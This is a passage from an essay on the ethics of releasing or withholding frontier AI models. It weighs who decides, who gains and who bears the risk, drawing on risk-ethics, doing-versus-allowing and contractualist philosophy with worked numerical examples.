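Needless delay can indeed hurt people who aren't born yet. Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs in 1962, and some of the American patients who waited in the 1980s for drugs already on sale in Britain were born after that, though it's unclear how much of the wait those rules caused.

Slower growth affects far more people. If a policy permanently cut growth from 2 to 1.9 percent a year, people would be 5 percent poorer after 50 years and 9 percent poorer after a century than they would otherwise have been. Even losing a single year of 2 percent growth would leave people about 2 percent poorer in every later year, as long as growth continued at that rate.

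After a century of 1.9 percent annual growth, people would still be 6.6 times as rich as today, compared with 7.2 times at 2 percent. Losing 9 percent of an income that high is less serious than losing it now, except for families that did not share in the growth. A catastrophe can also slow growth for decades, so failing to catch a dangerous model can leave descendants poorer as well. Holding back one model for a few months would probably have almost no effect on long-run growth.

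### Why later people have no customers, plaintiffs or voters among them

Someone born in 2080 can't pay a developer today to test a model for longer or to release it sooner. Markets give later buyers a little influence, because investors care what land or shares will sell for in the future. But if investors want a 5 percent return, an expected loss of $1 million in 100 years lowers an asset's price today by only about $7,600. Markets are even worse at pricing extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

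Courts need a plaintiff who exists and a defendant who can still pay. A developer may be long gone by 2080, and extinction would leave no plaintiffs. The non-identity problem is another obstacle. Parents have sued on behalf of children born with serious genetic disorders, arguing that doctors negligently failed to warn them of the risk. Most courts have rejected these "wrongful life" claims because, with better advice, the parents would have had a different child. People who owe their existence to a miss or a false alarm could face the same objection.

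Governments answer to people who can vote now. Many voters care about their children and grandchildren, which gives the next two generations some protection, but hardly anyone considers the people of 2500 when voting.

Living people sometimes protect later generations by protecting themselves. Patients who press for faster drug research also help future patients, and people who fear dying in a catastrophe have a reason to prevent extinction. Later generations are least protected from harm that nobody alive today will feel, such as damage that becomes serious only after a century.

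## When developers share the danger and outsiders share the gain

Later generations face the danger from a release but have no part in the decision. Most people alive today are in a mixed position, like the pensioner who is an owner, a customer and a potential victim. Calling her an insider or an outsider leaves out much of what she could gain or lose.

In 2007, the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more useful three-party model, which sorts people by their role in a risky decision: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed, who may suffer the harm. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, explain that one person can have two or all three of these roles. They use the model to study nuclear reactors that a company builds in one country and ships to another with different safety rules.

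Hermansson and Hansson also ask seven questions about how the roles are related. Here are some answers for a farmer who has never used AI, if a developer releases the biology model.

| Question | Answer for the farmer |
|---|---|
| How much do the people who face the risk gain from it? | A little, if the model leads to a drug that reaches his village |
| Is the division of risks and benefits fair? | Hardly, if the developer earns billions and he gets nothing |
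| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, with cheap vaccines or a fund for victims |
| How far do the people who face the risk decide on it? | He has no say |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | No, the developer has most of it |
| Are there people nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as his baby daughter |
| Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure? | Yes, through sales |

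Only the first three questions are about who gains and who loses. A developer could divide the gains fairly and still leave the farmer without information or a say.

Hansson (2018) turned the model into a procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst lists the people concerned and their roles, looks for troubling combinations of roles, and then weighs the risks and benefits for each person and how they are distributed.

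The procedure works for false alarms too. If a regulator holds back a safe model, the regulator is the decision-maker, and the patients who wait longer for a drug as a result are the risk-exposed. The regulator may also benefit by avoiding blame.

### Five ways to combine the roles

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff's *Five Types of Risky Situation* (2010) classifies risks by whether the same people decide, benefit and bear the harm, which gives five possible patterns.

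| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| One person decides, gains and faces the risk | An engineer follows a diet that a chatbot designed for her |
| One person decides, and another gains and faces the risk | A health official approves a medical chatbot for patients |
| One person decides and gains, and another faces the risk | A founder releases a model that endangers the farmer |
| One person decides and faces the risk, and another gains | A scientist volunteers to handle a dangerous virus to check a model's advice |
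| Three different people decide, gain and face the risk | A minister approves a laboratory's access to a model, which helps patients and endangers the laboratory's neighbours |

A rule that is sensible for one pattern of gains and risks can be wrong for another. The engineer can weigh her own gain against her own risk, and nobody else has much reason to object. If the founder weighs only his own gain and risk, he ignores how the decision affects the farmer.

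A real release usually involves several patterns at once, and the claim that developers gain while outsiders suffer describes only the third. The founder makes the decision, gains from it and faces some of the danger. His engineer also gains and faces danger, and she has a small say because she can object or resign. The paying user gains and faces danger, and so may the patient, but neither has a say. The pension-fund member is technically an owner, but a fund manager probably votes her shares. Only the farmer comes close to facing danger without any gain, and even he might get a vaccine as a result of the release.

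People who benefit from a risk can still have a complaint about who decided to impose it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* discusses residents of areas where companies test driverless cars. State officials approve the tests, and no law requires anyone to consult the residents. The paper compares the people who impose such risks to a domineering master. Waymo's crash record suggests that driverless cars may make many residents safer, but being safer doesn't give residents a say in whether the tests happen.

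Giving everyone at risk a veto wouldn't work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if everyone who faced a risk had to agree to it, any citizen could stop everybody else in town from driving. With frontier AI, 8 billion people could each veto a release, and if delay is also a risk, each could veto the delay too. It makes more sense to have somebody represent the people at risk when the decision is made.

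### Would fear of death make developers careful?

Some people argue that developers have enough reason to be careful because human extinction would kill them too, just as a plane crash would kill the pilot along with the passengers.

Whether this works depends on how much each person would gain compared with what they would lose. Suppose the only danger is extinction, and measure each person's gain from a safe release as the extra time alive that they would consider equally valuable. If *g* is the gain and *y* is the number of years they have left, they break even at odds of

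*p* / (1 − *p*) = *g* / *y*

The gains in this table are invented. The patient has a one in ten chance of getting a drug that would add five years to her life, so her expected gain is six months.

| Person | Gain if the model is safe | Years left | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1 year | 40 | 2.4% |
| Engineer | 3 months | 50 | 0.5% |
| Patient | 6 months | 5 | 9% |
| Paying user | 1 week | 40 | 0.05% |
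| Pension-fund member | 1 day | 20 | 0.01% |
| Farmer | None | 40 | 0% |

Fear of death restrains the founder. If the worst he could suffer were a financial loss as bad as losing two years of life, he would accept a 33 percent risk instead of 2.4 percent. But even 2.4 percent is about 50 times the risk the paying user would accept, although both would lose 40 years of life if they died.

The patient, an outsider with no say in the decision, would accept even more risk than the founder, so a developer that followed her wishes would be less careful than one that followed its founder's. The engineer is an insider, but her limit on risk is closer to the paying user's than to the founder's.

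The argument is much stronger if the gain is also shared. If the model added only a week to the founder's life, the maximum risk he would accept would be the same as the paying user's. They would also nearly agree about a superintelligence that gave everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model. Each would accept a risk of about 97 percent, and wealth or fame worth an extra year of life to the founder would hardly change his limit.

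The argument that developers share the danger and outsiders share the gain is strongest for a technology that would transform everyone's life and weakest for an ordinary release that mainly enriches its developer. Even when the founder and the user agree, they may both ignore later generations, and people whose lives the technology wouldn't lengthen would accept much less risk.

### When shared danger isn't enough

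A founder can gain power and a place in history as well as money. He may also want to keep AI away from someone he distrusts. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared what Google might do with very powerful AI. Most heads of large technology companies probably have more ordinary motives, such as profit and market share. For them, the table's gap between founder and user would be smaller, but a large fortune would still create a gap.

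A government can have a special reason to hurry too. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war that superintelligence would prevent, while humanity's chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year. The risk from launching superintelligence falls by a tenth each year as safety research improves. If the aim is simply to survive, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

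*s* / (*s* + *r*)

Here *s* is the yearly danger that a launch would remove, and *r* is the rate at which the launch becomes safer, about 0.105. The limit is about 1 percent for humanity as a whole and almost 9 percent for the threatened country. Even if the country's leaders sincerely want to survive, they could launch far too early for everyone else.

Optimism weakens the argument even if the founder has no more to gain than anyone else, because the danger deters him only to the extent that he believes in it. If the founder in the table thinks extinction is a tenth as likely as his own testers do, he will accept a risk that he puts at 2 percent and they put at 20 percent.

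Companies may also select for optimists. People who think a company takes too many risks may refuse to join it or may resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic. The people who stay are then more optimistic on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

But some leaders of AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a forum post arguing for restraint, quotes Sam Altman in January 2023 describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Both men kept building AI. Amodei's estimate would be far above the limit of the founder in the table, so optimism about the danger can't fully explain his decision to continue. He might expect much larger benefits, or think that his company adds only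 a little to an existing danger.

Fear of death, like fear of financial loss, deters a developer less if a rival would probably release an equally dangerous model anyway. If the chance of that were three in four, the founder's break-even risk would rise from 2.4 to 9 percent, provided he still got the whole gain.

The danger can also build up from releases that each seem acceptable. If five developers each release a model with a separate 2 percent chance of causing extinction, every founder is within the 2.4 percent limit, but together they create a risk of nearly 10 percent. No founder in the table would have accepted that much risk for a single release.

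If developers go faster than they want to because of their rivals, we would expect them to support rules that slow everyone down. Amodei has called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Anthropic's training delay is stronger evidence that he means it, because the company gave something up. But one developer's behaviour doesn't show that the others also want to go slower, and some may think the current pace is right.

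### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who aren't competing with each other can, as a group, release models too soon. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, the person most optimistic about the action decides for all of them.

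Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers, the chance that at least one mistakenly releases a dangerous model is 65 percent. This can be true even if all of them are terrified of extinction and have tested the model honestly. The chance would be lower if they all used the same tests and tended to make the same mistakes.

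Having several developers who could each release a model helps when the model is safe. If each of five developers independently had a 30 percent chance of wrongly holding back a safe model, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.2 percent. Having more developers therefore makes it more likely that a dangerous model is released and less likely that a safe one is withheld.

The problem reverses when any one party can veto a release. If each of five regulators has a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will block it. The most pessimistic regulator effectively decides for everyone. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in these situations should give more weight to what the others think. For example, if a developer learns that four competitors have held back a similar model, it should ask what they know before releasing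 its own.

### Disasters that insiders can survive

Sharing the danger matters much less when a disaster would kill only a small part of the population. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 1 percent of people, and the founder has no special protection. His expected loss from the epidemic would be 1 percent of his 40 remaining years, or about five months. Since he would gain the equivalent of a year from a safe release, fear for his own life would stop him only if the risk of an epidemic were above 71 percent.

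If early warning, a remote house and a vaccine cut the founder's chance of dying in an epidemic to 0.1 percent, the highest risk of an epidemic he would accept rises to 96 percent. The paying user, whose chance of dying in the epidemic is still 1 percent, would accept a risk of less than 5 percent. For this kind of disaster, lawsuits and a fall in the share price may restrain the founder far more than fear of death.

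Money doesn't guarantee protection from a virus. It can spread for weeks before anyone notices, and a founder who flies often may catch it before a farmer does. A remote house is of limited use to someone already infected. Wealth helps more once there is a vaccine or treatment to buy, as it did when rich countries got COVID-19 vaccines first.

In a cyberattack, a developer's staff may have the best available tools for defending themselves. If the danger is that AI gives a few people too much power, insiders may get that power. They would then gain from what outsiders fear, unless a government or a rival took the power from them.

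### When a benefit doesn't justify a risk

The benefit to outsiders doesn't by itself make release fair either, because some dangers are too great for a useful chatbot to make up for.

The median American user in the Stanford survey gained about $140 a year from AI. If a life is valued at an illustrative $10 million, that gain would offset an extra risk of death of about 1 in 70,000 a year. The average gain of about $1,500 would offset a risk of roughly 1 in 7,000. A user who faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be much worse off, even if she used the chatbot every day and liked it.

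Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that counts only expected deaths favours endangering the one person. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk.

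Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, but they all benefit from being able to drive. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, cites this condition as an alternative to adding up risks and benefits.

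The farmer has no frontier model to release, so he can't impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do with each other. Other benefits, such as vaccines or better weather forecasts, could compensate him, but only if they reach him. A drug that only richer patients can afford doesn't compensate him.

How strict the condition is depends on what counts as the system. If each release had to benefit everyone it put at risk, almost none would pass, because nearly every release gives some of those people nothing. Almost any release would pass if the system included all of modern technology, since the farmer probably benefits from some part of it, such as antibiotics. A more useful test would be whether AI's benefits to people like him outweigh its risks to them over several years.

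*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly recommends documenting the benefits for each identified group of beneficiaries and the remaining risks for each group that faces them, then using both to judge whether the distribution is fair. A developer that did this would have to say which benefits the farmer was supposed to get.

The same paper quotes Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". This is a good objection to a developer that justifies a known danger by promising cures it has no plan to deliver. It is less useful when the danger is uncertain too. Nobody knows whether the biology model would help an attacker or lead to a drug, so a regulator should demand evidence for both claims.

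### Who expects to gain

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 24 percent of American adults thought AI would benefit them personally, while 43 percent thought it would harm them. Among AI experts, 76 percent expected to benefit. Many of those experts earn their living from AI, so part of the gap may exist because they stand to gain more. They may also be more optimistic about the technology or know more about it.

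Opinions differ even more between countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey that asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Share who saw more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

These answers don't measure who actually gains or loses from AI. Americans own much of the AI industry and use chatbots far more than people in most poorer countries, but they were half as likely as Indonesians to see more benefits than drawbacks. People may be judging their own jobs, their country's prospects or what they have read about AI, and they may overlook gains and losses that are hard to trace to AI. Online surveys can also miss people without internet access, such as the farmer.

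Public opinion still matters to consent. If most people who face a risk would refuse it, a developer doesn't get their permission by calculating that they would benefit on average. But the surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show whether people would accept a particular release.

### Roles by type of danger

Dividing people into developers and outsiders is too simple, whether the error is a miss or a false alarm. The table lists the roles separately for each type of danger, and its last column covers developers' owners and staff.

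| Danger | Who decides | Who gains from the decision | Who faces the danger | Can insiders protect themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after a release | Developers, sometimes governments | Owners and staff; customers; perhaps the old and sick | Everyone, including later generations | No |
| AI-assisted epidemic after a release | Developers, sometimes governments | Owners, staff, researchers and some patients | Everyone, especially people without vaccines or hospitals | Partly |
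| Cyberattack after a release | Developers, and organisations that choose how to use AI | Owners, staff, programmers and other customers | Connected organisations and the people who depend on them | Partly |
| AI concentrates power | Developers and governments | Those who get the power | Citizens, workers and weaker countries | Often, if they keep the power |
| One developer delays a safe model | That developer or a government | Rivals, and officials who avoid blame | The developer, plus users with no good substitute | Partly |
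| All developers delay safe models | Governments, or developers together | Sellers of older alternatives, and officials who avoid blame | Users, developers and patients | Partly |

A developer's staff can partly avoid the harm of a delayed release because, although they lose sales, they may still be able to use the model while the public can't. An engineer with a rare disease could ask a withheld biology model about it, while a patient outside the company with the same disease would have to wait.

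The best remedy also depends on the type of danger. Making a founder pay more of the damages could make him more careful about an epidemic that he expects to survive. It would make him almost no more careful about extinction, because he already stands to lose his life and nobody would be left to collect damages. Having outsiders check his estimate of the extinction risk and stopping his rivals from going ahead without him would help more.

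## Whether causing a loss is worse than withholding a benefit

If we only add up gains and losses, a bystander who dies in an outbreak counts the same as a patient who dies waiting for a drug. Many people would object that the developer helped to kill the bystander but only failed to save the patient. If that difference matters, a miss can be worse than a false alarm even when outsiders lose equally from both.

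Suppose releasing a model would give each of 100 million users a benefit worth $10, whether or not anything went wrong. There is also a 1 percent chance that somebody would use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 bystanders. At $10 million a life, the attack would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss from release is $1 billion. Withholding the model would cost its users $1 billion in lost benefits. The two choices therefore cost outsiders the same, and comparing the totals gives no reason to prefer either.

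The argument for caution has three premises: releasing a dangerous model harms people, waiting only fails to help them, and harming needs a stronger justification than failing to help. If a loss the developer causes counted three times as much as an equal benefit it withholds, for example, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 1 percent to a third of 1 percent.

### Does release cause the harm?

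When an attacker kills people using knowledge he lacked until the developer supplied it, the developer's part looks more like enabling harm than doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several views of enabling, including Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's view that people should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. On that view, the first premise is too strong for a release that helps an attacker, but a weaker version still holds.

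The premise fits better when a model does damage by itself. Warren Quinn imagined a train passenger who could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought the passenger kills that person, even though he does nothing, because the train is acting for him. A developer that kept a profitable system running after it began attacking other companies would be in much the same position. Fiona Woollard argues that the way the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms society hasn't yet established.

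### Withholding help and blocking it

The second premise holds for most developers that delay a launch. In an example from Jeff McMahan, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village, and he phones to stop the payment. The villagers die, but he seems to have let them die rather than killed them.

In another of McMahan's cases, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy takes it away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper rather than merely let them die. McMahan explains that removing aid counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes the aid also provided it, and the aid either needs more of their effort or hasn't started working yet.

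By this test, if Anthropic had chosen to switch off Fable 5, it would merely have stopped helping, because the model ran only as long as the company kept it running. But the US government hadn't provided the model, so its order would count as doing harm to anybody the model would have saved. Matthew Hanser calls such cases "preventing people from being saved" and considers them no worse than allowing harm unless the thing the victims need belongs to somebody else, as Fable 5 did. Samuel Rickless disagrees with both and would treat even the removal of the net as allowing harm. Still, a government that bans a useful product does more than decline to help, which is a good reply to the second premise.

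Whether an outcome counts as a loss or a withheld benefit depends on the baseline, and people's choice of baseline can change with the wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the first plan as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plan as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent preferred it. Bostrom emphasises with his surgery analogy that people are already dying of disease every day. A late cure can likewise look like a loss or like a gain that hasn't arrived.

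Frances Kamm asks what would happen if the person deciding did not intervene. If a developer does nothing, there is no new model, so by waiting it allows patients to die. If a government does nothing, the developer releases the model, so a ban changes what happens to those patients.

Kamm's test is harder to apply where the law bans products until a regulator approves them, as it does with new drugs. A regulator that ignores an application then seems only to allow the resulting deaths, not to cause them. But it would be odd if a government could turn a harmful ban into an innocent omission just by making companies apply for approval first.

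### Why harming might need a better reason

In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Most people find it hard to see Jones as any better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, rather than how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason than a stranger to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a stranger. He also argued that a person's body would hardly belong to him if others could destroy it whenever they stood to gain more than he lost. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority, and doesn't explain why those should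 be rights against interference.

Jonathan Bennett thinks we judge killing more harshly than letting someone die because killing is usually easy to avoid, while saving someone often takes effort. When avoiding a killing and saving a life are equally easy, he sees no moral difference. Releasing a finished model takes very little effort, so if Bennett is right, a company that withheld a model it knew would safely save lives could be as much to blame as one that caused the same number of deaths.

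Without some limit, the third premise would also forbid almost everything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that whatever we do may have harmful effects in the distant future, so if harming is harder to justify than allowing harm, we should be as passive as possible. They argue that the chance of good effects doesn't solve the problem, because doing good has no special importance to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh replies that harming is harder to justify only if, judged beforehand, the act increases somebody's risk. That would excuse the release of an ordinary chatbot, but not a release with a known 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people.

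The third premise therefore seems a plausible reason for developers to require that benefits exceed harms by some margin. It doesn't determine how large the margin should be, and the threefold figure above is only an illustration.

The distinction is reversed for regulators. A regulator that permits a dangerous model fails to prevent deaths, while one that bans a safe model blocks help that a developer was willing to give. A developer may therefore have no duty to release a model that the government has a duty to permit, just as nobody has to open a restaurant but an official needs a good reason to close one.

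Unlike a passer-by, a regulator is responsible for protecting the public, so it has to answer for the harm it fails to prevent as well as the harm its bans cause. Similarly, almost everyone would condemn parents who don't feed their child, even though they have only failed to act, because feeding the child was their responsibility. Protective measures can also do great harm. According to *So severe and close restraint*, pandemic restrictions saved lives but caused massive harm through lost income, social isolation and suicide. Weighing both errors equally is therefore easier to defend for a regulator than for a developer.

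### Risks that people impose on each other

The legal scholar George Fletcher avoided the question of doing and allowing by asking whether people endanger each other equally. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he gave the example of a pilot, who endangers the people below while they pose no comparable danger to him. If his plane hits a house, the owner can claim compensation even if the pilot was careful. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision one can claim compensation only by showing that the other was negligent. Fletcher's principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

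A farmer who has never used AI is like the homeowner. Two developers whose models could each help start an outbreak are more like the two pilots, at least in their claims against each other.

Fletcher's principle gives victims a right to compensation, but not a right to stop the activity. In a 1910 case in Minnesota, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The court accepted that this was reasonable but still made the shipping company pay $500 for damage to the dock. Similarly, a developer could be justified in releasing a model and still owe the victims' families compensation. In the example this would be $100 billion, which the developer might no longer have.

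Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's principle. He argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. In the farmer's case, both considerations still suggest that the developer is responsible for the loss. They would suggest that a hospital is partly responsible if it profited from using a model and ignored a free security update.

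Hansson's requirement of a fair system of risks can forbid an activity as well as make it pay. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reaches it by repairing simpler rules:

1. A risk is acceptable if somebody gains more than it costs. This would let us endanger one person to enrich another.
2. The person at risk must gain more than she loses. She could then stop strangers from driving.
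3. People may also exchange the same risk, if each gains from the exchange. That allows driving, but not a factory that endangers you to make goods for someone else, even if another factory endangers him to make goods for you.
4. The whole system of risks must benefit each person. A lower class could still do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than with no society at all.
5. The system must also be fair.

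The bystanders in the example get nothing from the release, so Hansson's rule would permit it only if they got a fair share of the wider system's benefits. A patient who loses out because a release is delayed has a weaker claim under this rule, because Hansson's basic right is against risks created by other people's actions, and her disease isn't such a risk. She could still complain that a government that bans safe models is denying her a fair share of the system's benefits.

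### One release, three rules

Adding up expected welfare, the first rule, sets the limit for the example at a 1 percent risk of attack. The second gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Someone who dies young in the attack ends up much worse off than a user who misses a $10 benefit. The limit becomes

1% × (weight on users' gains / weight on victims' losses)

If the victims' losses count double, the limit is 0.5 percent. But if the users are also so poor that their gains count triple, the limit rises to 1.5 percent. Concern for the worse-off therefore doesn't always favour caution.

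The third approach, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, does not add up different people's gains and losses. An act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject, and the strength of each person's objection depends on what that person alone stands to lose. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recounts Scanlon's case of Jones, a worker receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. No viewer has a complaint as serious as his, so he should be rescued.

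If the attack were certain, this rule would forbid the release, because no user's $10 compares with a bystander's life. When the attack is only possible, contractualists disagree about whether to compare the complaints people would have before the harm or after it.

Judging a risk by the complaints people would have after the harm means counting the complaint of whoever would die, even if nobody yet knows who that is. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts that complaint in full only if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. A separate one-in-a-million risk of death to each of 100 million people would meet that test. A 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people at once would not, although both would kill 100 people on average. This is a serious weakness in a rule for AI, because the worst dangers from AI are unlikely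 disasters with many victims.

Steuwer thinks the distinction between guaranteed and possible harm is morally dubious. He suggests that contractualists who look at outcomes should reduce the worst-off person's complaint in proportion to the chance that no harm occurs. On the dollar scale used here, a 1 percent chance of death is a complaint worth $100,000, compared with a user's $10. The highest acceptable chance is then one in a million, and would be the same if the attack killed one person instead of 10,000.

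Johann Frick compares people's complaints before anyone is harmed. The strength of each bystander's complaint then depends on his own chance of dying, which depends on how many people the 10,000 victims might come from. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of attack under each rule.

| Rule | The victims would be 10,000 known people | They could be any 10,000 of 100 million | They could be any 10,000 of 8 billion |
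|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected welfare | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Count victims' losses double | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Strongest complaint after the harm, adjusted for probability | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Strongest complaint before the harm | 0.0001% | 1% | 80% |

Every rule permits release below one in a million, and if the victims are known, every rule forbids it above 1 percent. The rules differ most in the last column. The rule that compares complaints before the harm would allow an 80 percent chance of killing 10,000 people so that each user could gain $10, because no bystander would face more than a one-in-a-million risk. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to rely on this rule alone.

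### Known and unknown victims

Frick defends looking at prospects with a case that Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. The first vaccine saves everyone but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick chooses the second because it is in each child's interest, even though about 1,000 will probably die. But he rejects a third vaccine that would save 999,000 children and certainly fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can name.

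Rüger imagines that the doctors have tested the children and then lost the results. The same 1,000 are doomed, but the third vaccine now gives each child the same prospects as the second, so Frick's rule permits it. Rüger can't see why losing the results should make the third vaccine permissible.

Steuwer's view lies between theirs. If something like a gene already determines who would die, he counts those people's complaints as if we knew their names. He spreads the risk across everyone only when who would die is still a matter of chance. An engineered virus that killed only the 10,000 people with a rare gene would therefore belong in the first column of the table, even if nobody knew who they were. This seems better than Frick's rule, which gives a developer a reason not to find out who is vulnerable. Frick partly addresses this by excusing ignorance only when finding out would cost more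 than we could reasonably expect anyone to spend.

Known victims can also strengthen the case for release. Frick would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on cutting 100 future miners' risk of death from 3 to 1 percent, which would save two lives on average. By the same reasoning, a patient who will certainly die without the model has a stronger complaint than any of 100 million bystanders who each face a one-in-a-million risk, although 100 of them would die on average. Most victims of delay are statistical too, so this argument would seldom apply, and a developer could give that patient's doctors access without releasing the model to everybody. Frick concedes that his rule goes too far with 1,000 future miners, and in that case he would also consider the total number of deaths.

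Comparing only prospects also has an unpleasant result for compensation. Endörfer describes a farmer, Jeb, who loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Each of the ten million people under the flight paths had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. A promise of $500,000 to anyone injured is worth 50 cents beforehand to each of the ten million, so under a rule that compares only prospects, it would be better to give everybody a dollar in advance and Jeb nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous. If the 10,000 victims in the example could be anyone among 100 million bystanders, the developer could, under the same rule, pay each bystander a little over $10 before the release and owe the families of the dead nothing afterwards.
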